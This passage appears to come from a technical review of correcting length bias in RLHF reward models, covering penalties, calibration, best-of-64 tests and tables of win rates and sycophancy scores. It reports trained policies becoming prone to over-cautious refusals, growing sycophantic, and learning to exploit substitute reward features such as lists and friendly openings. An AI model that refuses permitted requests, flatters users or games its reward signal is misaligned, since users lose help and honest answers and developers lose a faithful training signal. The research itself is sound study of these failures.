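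The experiment is also a harsh test of the length penalty. Answers grew by only 12 tokens without it, so there was little length bias to correct, and Fein and colleagues had already found that this reward model penalised padding too heavily. The weaker penalty brought answers back to about their original length, with no effect on accuracy or confidence distinguishable from noise. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 29% to 52%. Even so, the drop shows that a standard length penalty can cause serious harm that the usual checks don't detect.

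Another group retested a fixed length penalty with PPO on three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The win rate still fell late in training, and the policies became prone to over-cautious refusals. The penalty may not have caused the refusals, because the group didn't compare them with those of an unpenalised policy.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects.

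Their argument uses the normal model again. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each in standard units, and the correction deletes length. The trained policy's averages then change by

change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β

These covariances describe the reference policy's answers. If its longer answers hedge more, the first covariance is negative and the correction raises confidence. If its longer answers are better, the correction lowers quality. The covariances may differ in a test set written by other models.

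The same correction gets the same result on the same test set for four constructed reference policies, but its actual effects differ. It works without side effects for the first policy, improves quality but also changes confidence for the second, changes confidence and lowers quality for the third, and only lowers quality for the fourth. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the test set wouldn't help tell these cases apart, because the missing information is about answers outside it.

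A length correction can also cause problems by changing the reward's scale. Halving every score, for example, leaves the reward model's accuracy unchanged but has the same effect as doubling β. The policy's answers may then get shorter only because training is weaker. Reporting the spread of scores before and after the correction would make this detectable.

The theorem shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are. It has an exception that favours on-policy data. If the test answers come from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(r/β) and estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives, because the sample contains few of them.

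### Testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then tested post-hoc calibration and the padding direction with best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval prompts and maths problems. They selected the response that each of the five reward models described earlier scored highest, before and after each correction.

Calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the AlpacaEval answers together. But best-of-64 selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On the maths problems it rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

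Pooling different kinds of request, as in the earlier example of essays and capital cities, can cause this. Suppose the essays have about 650 tokens and score 3, and the capital-city answers have about 30 tokens and score 1. Each token then appears to add about 0.003 points. Subtracting that amount for every token creates a bias against length where there was none, putting a 700-token essay 0.32 points behind an equally good 600-token one.

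| Reward model | Win rate after calibration | Win rate after removing the padding direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

These are length-controlled win rates against the answers that the uncorrected reward model picked, so 50% means no change. Most of the changes are small, but calibration made two of the five reward models worse, and removing the padding direction made one worse. On the maths problems, calibration cut AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%, and removing the padding direction noticeably improved only DeBERTa's accuracy, from 32.8% to 36.4%.

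The comparison probably favours the padding direction, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop that method and ran calibration only at γ = 1, without tuning it for each reward model. Calibration's developers reported gains of about 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate after DPO. Still, the test shows that a correction can pass on pooled answers but fail on the comparisons made during selection.

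### Thirty works, no complete test

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from their own best-of-64 test. Another twelve reported better results from the trained policy but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None measured how confident the trained policy sounded.

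This doesn't mean the corrections failed. The standard is hard to meet, because a developer can always think of another feature to measure. Some of the twelve corrections have good evidence of overall benefit. In *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023), for instance, human judges preferred the corrected policy's shorter answers 57% of the time. A user may gladly accept a slightly more confident model if its answers are better overall. However, the survey shows that the claim to have removed length bias without changing anything else is so far untested.

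### Checking the policy's own answers

Developers can check a length correction for side effects by testing it on answers from the policy trained with it. A correction fitted on off-policy answers reflects how length, quality and confidence are related in those answers, and they may be related differently in the trained policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run or best-of-N selection, with and without the correction, using at least two starting models. The developer then compares the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers.

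A length penalty might encourage sycophancy, because agreeing with someone can take fewer words than disagreeing. Among 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the user's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average. But in the GRPO experiment, there was no clear change in how often the model gave in to objections.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu and colleagues came closer to this kind of test than most. They adjusted a reward model's final weights to reduce its reliance on several features at once, chosen separately for each dataset. They then trained two policies with GRPO against the original and edited versions of a Mistral-based reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers for quality, needless verbosity and sycophancy.

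| Policy and reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B, original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B, edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

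The edited reward model reduced verbosity and sycophancy without lowering the judge's quality ratings. The result is promising, but such ratings might not reflect a loss of factual accuracy like the one in the GRPO experiment.

Their tests of the reward models themselves are less informative about overcorrection. One of the largest average gains, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on the Arena pairs described earlier, in which the user always preferred the much shorter answer. A reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on these pairs.

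### Matching the correction to the cause

The right correction depends on whether annotators prefer length itself or the longer answers mostly come from a source whose answers they prefer for other reasons. The regression in the section on cross-stage pairs, which has one term for training stage and one for length, helps distinguish these cases.

If the length term stays large, R-DPO, BA-DPO or removing a padding direction could all be suitable. To choose the correction's strength, the developer needs outside evidence of how much of the preference is bias, such as annotators' choices between an answer and a padded copy of it. It also helps to test the correction at a quarter, half and three-quarters of full strength. If a weaker version improves quality and the full one doesn't, full strength is too much. If no version improves quality, the correction is probably removing something useful.

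If length no longer predicts the preference labels after controlling for the training stage of the model that wrote each answer, a length penalty targets the wrong feature. The lists and friendly openings typical of the later stage would still predict the labels, and the policy could learn to produce those instead. The best solution is to collect labels on pairs of answers from the same stage. Drawing answers from a wider mix of models also helps, but only partly.

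Developers who already have cross-stage pairs can balance them by source. If the later stage won 7,500 of 10,000 pairs, keeping 2,500 wins for each stage stops the later stage's habits from predicting the label. This discards half the data and has the same weakness as balancing by length. If the later stage won because it was more accurate, the earlier stage's answer wins 75% of the balanced pairs in which both answers are equally accurate.

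Another option is to add a stage term to the reward model's loss, as BA-DPO does with a declared feature, and discard the term after training. No experiment here tested this. It should work better if the data also contain same-stage pairs, because the stage term is zero for those pairs and the reward model can fit those choices only from the answers themselves.

Many datasets will have both problems. Labelling within a stage first lets developers estimate length bias separately from the effect of the source. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levels off, so that estimate won't stay accurate for long as the policy's answers get longer. A per-token penalty that suits a policy writing 80-token answers would be far too strong for one writing 300-token answers, so developers should refit the penalty on fresh samples after each round of training.
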